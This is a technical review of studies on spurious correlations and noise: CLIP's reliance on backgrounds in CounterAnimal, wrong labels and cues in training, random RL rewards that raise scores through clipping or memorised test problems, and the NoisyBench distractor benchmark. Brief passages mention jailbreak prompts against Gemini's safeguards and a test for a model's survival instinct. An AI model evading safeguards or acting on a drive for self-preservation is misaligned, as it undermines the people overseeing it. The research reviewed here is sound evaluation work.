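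$$z_{\text{animal}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_1 y,\ \sigma_1^2), \qquad z_{\text{background}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_2 a,\ \sigma_2^2), \qquad \Pr(a = y) = p$$

The symbol 𝒩 stands for a bell curve with the given mean and variance. The theorem assumes that:

- the background almost always agrees with the animal in training, so that *p* approaches 1 as the number of training pairs *n* grows
- the background signal is less noisy than the animal signal (σ₂ < σ₁)
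- the background signal is strong: μ₂ ≥ (σ₁² + 2)/2, with μ₁ set to 1
- the image and text encoders are linear, their inputs have at least on the order of *n* dimensions, and training uses a simplified, linear version of CLIP's loss.

The trained model then gives the animal a weight *A* and the background a weight *B*, and its score varies with a standard deviation *s*:

$$A = 1 + \sigma_1^2, \qquad B = 2\mu_2 p - 1, \qquad s = \sqrt{A^2\sigma_1^2 + B^2\sigma_2^2}$$

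When the background disagrees with the animal, the two pull in opposite directions. When they agree, they add up. With high probability over the training data,

$$\text{error}(a \neq y) \geq \Phi\!\left(\frac{B - A}{s}\right) - o(1), \qquad \text{accuracy}(a = y) \geq \Phi\!\left(\frac{A + B}{s}\right) - o(1)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and *o*(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Suppose that σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 0.5, μ₂ = 2 and *p* is practically 1. Then *A* = 2, *B* = 3 and *s* = 2.5. The model is right at least 98% of the time when the background agrees with the animal, and wrong at least 66% of the time when it disagrees.

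The assumptions already contain much of this conclusion. When *p* is close to 1, the condition on μ₂ amounts to requiring that *B* be at least as large as *A*, so the background is assumed to outweigh the animal. The theorem shows that CLIP's training doesn't prevent a model from using a strong background cue, but not that cues in real web data are that strong, or that ordinary training on labels would do better.

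Water snakes fit the theorem poorly. They produced the largest drop of any animal for the model used to choose the groups, from 68.87% in water to 1.23% on the ground. Yet the search of LAION-5B found 34 of them in water and 29 on the ground, so *p* would be nearer one half than 1. The name may partly explain the drop, because CLIP compares the picture with the words "water snake", and a picture without water matches those words less well. An ImageNet classifier learns numbered classes and never processes their names. "Water ouzel" and "ice bear" could cause the same problem.

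Wang and colleagues also tested CLIP models on ColoredCOCO, a set of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In the training images, each kind appeared on its own colour 80% of the time, and in the test images the colours were mismatched. They trained existing CLIP models further on these images, some with CLIP's own objective and some with ordinary labels. One CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 68.33% on the mismatched images before this training, but afterwards only 0.78% with CLIP's objective and 5.33% with labels. ViT-B/16 scored higher with CLIP's objective and short captions (21.00%) than with labels (1.33%). Neither method protected the models from the change in colours, which supports the theorem's main point, although the difference between the methods was large for ViT-B/16.

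### Groups chosen by one model's failures

The paper claims that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. Among the ImageNet models, a ViT-B/16 lost 9.99 points between the easy and hard groups, and ConvNeXt-L, a more recent design, lost 7.65. CLIP models with a ViT-B/16 encoder lost between 14 and 21. There were exceptions, including the best CLIP model, a ViT-H/14 trained on a larger filtered dataset, which lost only 6.56.

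However, the groups were chosen using a CLIP model, the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION400M, and that model has the largest drop, 30.18 points. A hypothetical example shows why this is expected. Two models classify 100 photographs of one animal on each of four backgrounds.

| Background | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 76% | 66% |
| Rock | 72% | 73% |
| Water | 68% | 69% |
| Sand | 64% | 72% |
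| Mean | 70% | 70% |

The models are equally accurate overall, but each looks less robust when the tester uses its results to pick the easy and hard groups. If the tester uses Model A's results, grass is easy and sand is hard. Model A then loses 12 points from the easy group to the hard one, while Model B gains 6. If the tester uses Model B's results, rock is easy and grass is hard, and Model B loses 7 points while Model A gains 4.

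Some of the differences in such a table would be due to chance. CounterAnimal has on average about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs per animal. If a model is 70% accurate on both groups, the difference between its measured accuracies has a standard deviation of about five points, which is as large as the threshold for keeping an animal. But chance can't explain most of the result, because the accuracy of the model used to select the animals dropped by at least 10 points on each of the 45.

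Comparison with other CLIP models gives a better estimate of the selection effect. The two ViT-B/32 models trained on LAION2B and on OpenAI's data lost about 24 points each, so perhaps six of the 30 points lost by the selecting model were specific to it. When Wang and colleagues replaced their single caption with the average of 80 differently worded ones, the selecting model's drop fell to 23.46 points, only about three more than the other two models lost with the same captions. They infer that their procedure had overfitted mainly to the caption's wording. It had also overfitted on particular animals. A ViT-B/16 trained on the same data as the selecting model scored 9.27 points higher on beavers against the "hard" background than against the "easy" one.

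To test how much the choice of model mattered, Wang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to pick the groups. They called the resulting set CounterAnimal-I. The table compares the accuracy drops on the two sets.

| Model | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION400M (picked the groups for CounterAnimal) | 30.18 | 19.71 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION400M | 20.94 | 20.49 |
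| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION2B | 20.00 | 16.53 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN2B | 14.42 | 14.64 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (picked the groups for CounterAnimal-I) | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.65 | 12.67 |

The ResNet-50 now has the largest drop of any model, and the ImageNet ViT-B/16's drop almost doubles. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure works for any kind of model and that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious features. That seems right, but it weakens their claim about ImageNet models. If each family does worse on the set selected using one of its own members, neither set can show which family is more robust in general.

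Averaging the results from the two selections is a crude way to balance them. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 then loses 14.2 points, about the same as the CLIP model trained on DFN2B (14.5) and less than the one trained on LAION2B (18.3). By this measure the ImageNet model does at least as well as CLIP, but it has the advantage of having trained on exactly these 1,000 classes. A safer conclusion is that CLIP's large lead on altered versions of ImageNet doesn't carry over to these photographs. A fairer test would choose the groups without using any of the models it compares, for instance by how often each background occurs in the training data.

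### Background or lookalike species?

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) disputes the assumption behind all of this, that the background causes the drop. The paper introduces a method for finding which part of a picture a CLIP model's answer depends on. The method groups similar patches, blocks each group in turn from influencing the result, and measures how far the match between the picture and the label falls. A segmentation program then outlines the animal, and a wrong answer counts as background-driven if the important patches lie mostly outside the outline.

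Agarwal and colleagues' CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background accounted for only 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. These percentages must be shares of the errors rather than of all photographs, because confusion between similar-looking species accounts for 60.4% on the same scale, more than the total error rate in either group. The researchers identified these confusions by giving GPT-4o the names of the true and predicted classes and asking whether they look alike. They conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on the background.

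The two shares are close, but they apply to different numbers of errors. Background-driven errors occurred on 2.0% of all photographs in the easy group and 3.4% in the hard group. By this method, the background directly explains 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, or about a tenth.

The true figure could be much higher, because the method examines only wrong answers, and a model may also be right because of the background. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP recognised a water ouzel from the surrounding water. CounterAnimal also includes two similar birds, the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. The ptarmigan is easy to recognise on snow and hard on grass, and the prairie chicken is the reverse. A model that can't tell them apart by their plumage can still get most of the easy photographs right by relying on the snow or the grass. On the hard photographs, the background no longer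 helps. If the model then responds to the bird and picks the wrong species, the method counts the error as a confusion between lookalikes, even though the photograph is hard because of its background.

The animals can also differ between the groups. Ptarmigans and Arctic foxes are white in winter and brown in summer, so the ones on grass will often be a different colour from the ones on snow. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, and Agarwal and colleagues mention differences in pose as a likely reason for errors on flamingos. Prairie chickens don't turn white, but the selecting model's accuracy on them still fell from 59.85% on grass to 17.24% on snow.

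Agarwal and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their own benchmark, COVAR, by putting the same object on different backgrounds. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including vehicles and furniture as well as animals, and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop was over 50 points for slugs, water ouzels and alligator lizards, but chimpanzees and warplanes showed little or no drop.

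This result is hard to reconcile with their error analysis. This model got 47.8% of the edited pictures wrong, and they classed 15.6% of those errors as background-driven. That is about 7.5 pictures in every 100, yet accuracy fell by almost 24 points when only the background was supposed to change. Either the method misses much of the background's influence, as it would with the ptarmigans, or the editing damaged the objects or made the pictures look artificial, and probably both happened. Some of the combinations are very strange, such as a great white shark in a living room, and a loss of accuracy on those is weak evidence about more plausible scenes. Replacing some backgrounds with others of the usual kind would show how much of the loss comes from the editing itself.

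COVAR also varies the object's size, angle and position in the frame. Making the object smaller was especially damaging. For a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp1B, it cut accuracy from 62.2% to 32.6% and raised the background-driven share of errors from 15.7% to 30.2%. CounterAnimal excludes photographs in which the animal is small, so it may leave out the cases in which CLIP relies on the background most.

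In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation program to separate the objects in each CounterAnimal photograph, painted everything except the chosen object grey, and cropped the picture around it. Removing the background this way reduced the gap between the groups from 15.0 points to 8.5 for CLIP ViT-L/14. If the background were the only cause, the gap should have disappeared.

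They had used the correct label to choose which object to keep, which nobody could do in practice. But when they chose by how confident a group of models was about each object, the gap was almost the same, at 8.8 points. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes an outline of the object as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the full picture, including the background.

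Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may be about eight to ten points harder for reasons other than the background. This is the most useful estimate so far because it comes from comparing the same photographs with and without their surroundings. It suggests that the background accounts for somewhat less than half of the gap for this model. But cropping also makes small animals larger, so part of the 6.5-point improvement may be due to size.

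### Vision-language models and missing objects

Wang and colleagues also tested two models that combine a CLIP-style image encoder with a large language model. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell 8.26 percentage points from the easy group to the hard group, and LLaVA-1.5's fell 9.97. These drops are small in absolute terms, but both models were inaccurate even on the easy group. LLaVA-1.5 recognised only 40.06% of the easy photographs, although it had just 20 labels to choose from. Its accuracy was a quarter lower on the hard group, compared with about a sixth lower for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 given the same labels.

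A more direct test for such a model is to show it the usual background without the object and see whether it reports the object anyway, since there is then no pose, plumage or similar species to confuse it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes three tests of this kind. The baseline model reported the missing object in 61.2% of pictures that showed only the background, in 64.8% of those from which an editing program had erased the object, and in 56.0% of those that kept only a suggestive cue. Further training to weaken the link between objects and their usual surroundings reduced these rates to between 12% and 23%. The paper uses LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model, as the baseline in another test, so the rates may be very different for the leading commercial systems of 2026.

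Researchers still use CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, includes it as evidence that CLIP's answers depend partly on the background. The photographs can't support a much stronger claim than that.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the photographs in a more controlled experiment. It pairs similar animals, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and trains a classifier on examples in which each species appears on only one background. Most of the test photographs show each species on the other's background, so a classifier that has learned only the background will get nearly all of those wrong. Because the experimenters create the spurious feature themselves, they know exactly how strong it is. But the test measures how easily a model picks up a new background cue during further training,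 not how much CLIP relied on backgrounds before that training.

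## Training on noisy data: wrong labels, spurious cues and random rewards

Experimenters can measure the effect of noise in the same controlled way by adding a known amount of error to clean training data, training otherwise identical models and comparing them. Researchers have tried this with pretraining labels, with the example answers that turn a language model into an assistant, and with the rewards in reinforcement learning.

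### Wrong labels in pretraining

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained ResNet-50 image models on two datasets. In ImageNet, they changed some labels to another class, chosen uniformly at random. In a 15-million-image part of YFCC, which they used to train CLIP models, they replaced some captions with those from other pictures. They set the share of wrong labels or captions to 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30%.

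They then froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its features, the numbers the network uses to represent a picture. For the in-domain tests, they used 14 tasks, such as recognising flowers, aircraft or types of land in satellite images, and trained and tested the classifier on pictures from the same dataset. For the OOD tests, they trained the classifier on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested it on others, such as sketches and clip art. "OOD" here therefore refers to the classifier's training data, not the network's, so satellite images count as in-domain even though they are very unlike most of ImageNet.

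On the in-domain tasks, average accuracy rose until 5 or 10% of the labels were wrong, then fell. On the OOD tasks, accuracy fell with any noise and kept falling as the noise increased. A developer who ran only the in-domain tests could conclude that mislabeling 5% of the data did no harm.

To explain this, Chen and colleagues examined how each network spreads its features over different directions. They put the features of all the pictures in a dataset into a table and calculated its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the table lies along each direction. From each value's share of the total, they computed two quantities:

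$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{SVE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{LSVR} = -\ln p_1$$

Singular value entropy (SVE) is high when the features are spread evenly over many directions. Despite its name, the largest singular value ratio (LSVR) is high when the largest singular value is a small share of the total. If the singular values change from 8, 1 and 1 to 4, 3 and 3, SVE rises from 0.64 to 1.09 and LSVR from 0.22 to 0.92.

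Noise in pretraining raised both. Chen and colleagues argue that with a little noise, the extra directions help a new classifier tell classes apart, but with more, the network uses them to memorise wrong labels. In their view, noise also weakens the main directions, which carry over best from one style of picture to another, so OOD accuracy falls even when there is little noise. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a correlation. SVE keeps rising while in-domain accuracy goes up and then down, so SVE can't distinguish a useful spread from a harmful one.

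Their repair method, NMTune, leaves the pretrained network unchanged and passes its features through a small two-layer network. The training loss adds three terms to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{COV}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SVD}}), \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

The first extra term keeps the new features close to the old ones, the second discourages different features from carrying the same information, and the third strengthens the features' main direction. With NMTune, the network pretrained on clean labels was again the best on in-domain tasks, and the gap in OOD performance narrowed between it and the network pretrained with 5% label noise.

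Chen and colleagues also applied NMTune to existing models that had been trained on noisy data. For a CLIP ViT-L trained on LAION2B, average OOD accuracy rose from 66.89% to 70.47%. However, the two-layer network without the three extra terms already reached 69.50%, so most of the improvement came from the added layers. They also had no version of this model trained on clean data for comparison, so NMTune may just be a better way to adapt a model, whether or not its training data were noisy.

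### Words and dates that accompany correct answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on examples of good answers, a stage called post-training. Suppose that in 90% of these examples the correct solution to an arithmetic problem contains the word "number" and the incorrect one does not. A model could fit most of the training data either by learning to do the arithmetic or by learning that good answers contain "number".

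In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built training sets with spurious cues for three tasks: arithmetic word problems, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints, such as a maximum sentence length. The cue was either a feature that always accompanied the correct answer, such as a particular word or date, or an unusually narrow range of correct answers. In one arithmetic set, for example, they added a final step such as "divide it by 20" so that every answer lay between 1 and 5. Each cue affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

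They compared three training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the correct answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) has a similar aim but needs only a good or bad mark for each answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, with 10% and 90% of the examples affected.

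| Task and cue | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: answer late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
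| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On two further instruction tasks, most of the models scored close to zero at both levels, so those results reveal little.

The word cues made almost no difference, probably because a model that writes its own answers can learn to use "number" and still get the arithmetic right. An image classifier, by contrast, has to give a single label, and it can base that label on the background instead of the animal. The tests also scored only correctness, so a needless word would not have lowered the score. Some of the chosen words, such as "the" and "in", appear in most English answers anyway.

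Another problem with the date cue is that it isn't always spurious. In the example that Shuieh and colleagues print, the preferred answer contains a date because the question is when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut.

Accuracy fell most with the narrow set in which the preferred answer was always "no answer". SFT accuracy dropped to 10.8% when 90% of the examples were affected. The shortcut was an obvious one, since nearly all the answers the model had learned to imitate were the same.

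Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are better for arithmetic, that SFT is better for questions about documents, and that no method is best everywhere. But they ran SFT for three passes through the data and DPO and KTO for only one, and SFT's learning rate was four times KTO's and almost seven times DPO's. SFT may have changed the models more because of these settings, which could also explain why its scores moved furthest in both directions. The study also has no set with 0% of the examples affected, so the drops measure only the effect of going from a weak cue to a strong one.

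### Rewards from a coin toss

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a program usually checks each of the model's answers and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced these rewards with worse ones. One version rewarded half of all answers at random. Another rewarded only answers that matched a specific wrong answer, the one the model had given most often for that problem.

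They used a training method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward *r* with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if this advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Random rewards should therefore raise and lower an answer's likelihood equally often, whether the answer is good or bad.

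Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, improved greatly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy before | Gain from correct rewards | Gain from random or wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 29.1 points | 21.4 (random), 24.1 (wrong) |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 15.5 points | Little or none |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | About 7 points | None |

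Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, also improved clearly when it was rewarded for wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 70% or 0.1%. It failed to improve only when no answer received a reward.

The gains were much smaller on the 2025 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition. These problems were written after the models' training data ended. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

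### Why random rewards can raise a score

Shao and colleagues found that before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in about 28% of the others. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6%. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

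Greater use of code can't explain the whole gain, though. If the accuracies with and without code had stayed the same, it would have raised overall accuracy to only about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python, rewarding wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH-500 as much as before. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards also improved performance on two kinds of logic puzzle for a Llama model that almost never used code.

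The training algorithm may also contribute. GRPO limits how far each update can go by comparing a token's new probability with its old one, where a token is a word or part of a word. Once the ratio *r* of the two leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the algorithm ignores any reward that would push it further out, but still responds to one that would push it back. This is called clipping. When rewards are random, the pushes inside the range cancel out on average, and only a pull back towards the range remains:

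$$\text{average push on } r = \begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } r < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \leq r \leq 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } r > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ε = 0.2. The algorithm would pull down a token with an old probability of 0.85 only if its new probability exceeded 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the algorithm can only pull that token up. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can leave the range in either direction, at 0.4 or 0.6, so it has no such bias. Random rewards can therefore make tokens that were already very likely even more likely.

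When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved or got worse by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation. Its abstract adds that random rewards can produce large gains without any genuine improvement in ability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026), by a different team from the label-noise study, disputes how much clipping explains. It finds that clipping makes a model more confident, but that this alone isn't enough to improve its answers. It proposes that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

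A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it completed none.

To rule out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five and ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. They conclude that memorised test problems are the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. The completions are strong evidence that the model had seen these problems. The training experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because long sums with fractions differ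 from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model. They also had to give partial credit for close answers, since the model almost never produced all the decimals.

Part of the gain may come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training without the standard chat format, and that training largely brought the model up to that higher score. Shao and colleagues report in a post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points compared with Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did.

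### Random rewards on new problems

Memorised problems can't explain all of the results. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2-7B. One was saved at the end of the main pretraining stage, and the other after training on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected, task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and ran each combination 16 times.

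| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical answers and rewards, so the difference must depend on the model itself and not on how many wrong answers happened to be rewarded. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version had abilities it was not yet using reliably, and that training with random rewards sometimes brought them out.

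Another experiment used random tokens in place of the problems. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random-token prompts had no correct answers, so the improvement can't have come from rewarding correct solutions by luck.

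The best runs, however, overstate the typical gain. In the second row of the table, one run gained 66.5 points, while the gains of all 16 add up to about 72, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. Picking the best run also requires a test with correct answers, which random rewards don't provide. This helps reconcile the study with Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards gave no reliable gain on new arithmetic.

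The explanations are partly compatible, because clipping or chance can strengthen a habit such as writing code, following the answer format or recalling a known solution. Memorisation probably accounts for much of the MATH-500 result but not for the gains on new problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, still describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

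None of this shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B tolerates noise. A model that tolerates noise learns what correct feedback would have taught it even when some of the feedback is wrong, and random rewards contain nothing to learn. On MATH-500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones, so noise could remove only roughly 7.7 points, and a method that ignored the rewards completely could still look robust. For OLMo2-7B, however, correct rewards added 15.5 points, and nearly all of that gain disappeared with random rewards. A better test would mix known proportions of wrong rewards into correct ones, use new problems and several model families, and subtract the gain from purely random rewards. The general-audience summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random rewards as a control.

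### Random errors and the errors of web data

Injected noise lets researchers attribute a change in accuracy to a known number of errors, which is almost impossible with web data. But injected errors are much more evenly spread than real ones.

Suppose a dataset with 1,000 classes contains 1,000 photographs of huskies, 30% of them mislabelled. If the errors are uniformly random, as in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the 300 mislabelled huskies are scattered over the 999 other classes. Hardly any class receives more than two, so "husky" is still by far the most common label for a husky. On the web, most of the 300 might be labelled "wolf", and the mistake might be most common when there is snow in the picture. The error rate is the same, but the model can now learn to confuse huskies with wolves and to associate snow with wolves. The benefit of 5% random errors on in-domain tasks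 therefore doesn't show how much web noise is safe. An overall error rate of 5% can also hide much higher rates in a few classes.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows how much the pattern of errors can matter. Rewarding the model's most common wrong answers made training unstable, but performance collapsed quickly when the reward for every answer was proportional to how wrong it was.

Researchers can make label errors more realistic by collecting mistakes that people made. CIFAR-N, an image dataset that Chen and colleagues cite, contains such mistakes for small photographs, and they depend on what is in the picture. But the experimenter can no longer choose which errors occur, and has to separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of pictures that are hard to label.

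## NoisyBench: irrelevant material in prompts, retrieved documents and tool outputs

A model trained on clean data would still receive noisy input in use, because much of its input comes from other programs. A language model takes in a single long text, its prompt, and the user's question may be a small part of it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages that seem related to the question and adds them to the prompt. A chat service adds the earlier turns of the conversation. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a shop's order database. The model writes a request, a program runs it, and the result goes into the prompt before the model's next step.

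Some of the material a model receives will be useless. A search for a footballer may return a passage about his namesake, a chemistry question may follow an hour of chat about recipes, and a database query may time out. Tests with clean prompts only measure how well a model answers without such material.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, put the clutter back. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, uses 11 existing datasets. Three need retrieved passages, three contain hard reasoning problems, and three test what the paper calls alignment, which includes avoiding stereotypes. In the other two, the model uses tools to serve the customers of a shop and an airline. Each of the 2,766 questions comes in four versions:

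- alone
- after documents on unrelated subjects
- after other people's conversations with a chatbot
- after "hard negatives", which resemble the question but don't help to answer it.

The retrieval datasets already contained hard negatives. For the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote hard negatives under instructions to make the problem harder without changing the correct answer. Most of the added texts are more than 12,000 tokens long.

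The table shows each model's average score on the clean questions and how much of that score it lost with each kind of distractor.

| Model | Clean score | Unrelated documents | Unrelated chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | −9.0% | −19.6% | −38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | −25.3% | −17.9% | −34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | −15.1% | −23.8% | −30.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | −7.6% | −19.3% | −35.4% |
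| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | −15.2% | −16.1% | −40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | −22.6% | −20.4% | −43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | −64.2% | −29.2% | −80.6% |

The median loss was about 15% with unrelated documents, 20% with unrelated chats and 38% with hard negatives. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The paper's abstract speaks of drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, but that figure belongs to the weakest model in the table. It also owes a lot to the method of averaging. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the 11 scores:

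$$H = \frac{11}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_{11}}}$$

A single score near zero sharply lowers a harmonic mean. With hard negatives, the small DeepSeek model's score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. If the shop score had stayed at 10.2, the mean would have been 18.6. With ordinary averages, the DeepSeek model's loss is about 45%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's is 29% instead of 38%.

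The losses also varied widely across datasets. Hard negatives cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on one retrieval dataset and from 74.8 to 25.2 on the shop tasks. Its score fell by less than two points on another retrieval dataset, and only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

### Distractors that bear on the question

BBQ, one of the alignment datasets, tests for stereotypes, often with questions that the text doesn't answer. The right answer is then that nobody can tell. When hard negatives were added, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 93.0 to 33.7 and Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 94.0 to 60.5. With unrelated documents, the two models scored 87.0 and 90.0. Lee and colleagues cite the hard-negative scores as evidence that random material alone can make a model misaligned, but hard negatives aren't random material.

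Some of the hard negatives are also relevant to the question. One question names two parents who refused to sign a permission slip and asks which of them strictly obeys their husband. The added text tells stories about the same two people, and in one of them the woman accepts her husband's view. A model that uses this text to pick her is marked wrong, because the correct answer is still listed as "not enough information". Part of the drop on BBQ may therefore come from an error in the test.

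Unrelated text also caused some failures of the same kind. One question mentions a lawyer and a bartender and asks who did very well in high school. In the example Lee and colleagues give, the model correctly declined to choose when it saw the question alone. After a set of unrelated documents, it picked the lawyer and cited "stereotypical narratives" about bartenders. Unrelated chats also lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7 on a test for signs of a survival instinct. The claim about random material therefore has some support, though not from the figures the paper cites for it.

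Distractors sometimes helped a model resist attacks. When Lee and colleagues put unrelated documents before prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Gemini-2.5-Pro's refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 49.0%. Its refusals of harmless requests did not rise, so it had not simply become more cautious. They suspect that the unrelated documents make an attack easier to detect. The documents may also just make the model worse at following the attack's instructions, as they do with other instructions.

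### Longer reasoning under noise

All seven models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often let such models write more in the hope of better answers. To test whether this helps under noise, Lee and colleagues collected five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. On clean questions, longer answers were more accurate on two datasets and less accurate on two others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset in the comparison. Lee and colleagues conclude that more computation at answer time makes results worse when distractors are present.

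The experiment doesn't quite establish that. Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but a model may also write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. To find the cause, an experimenter would have to set the length, for example by allowing the same model 1,000 tokens on one run and 10,000 on another.

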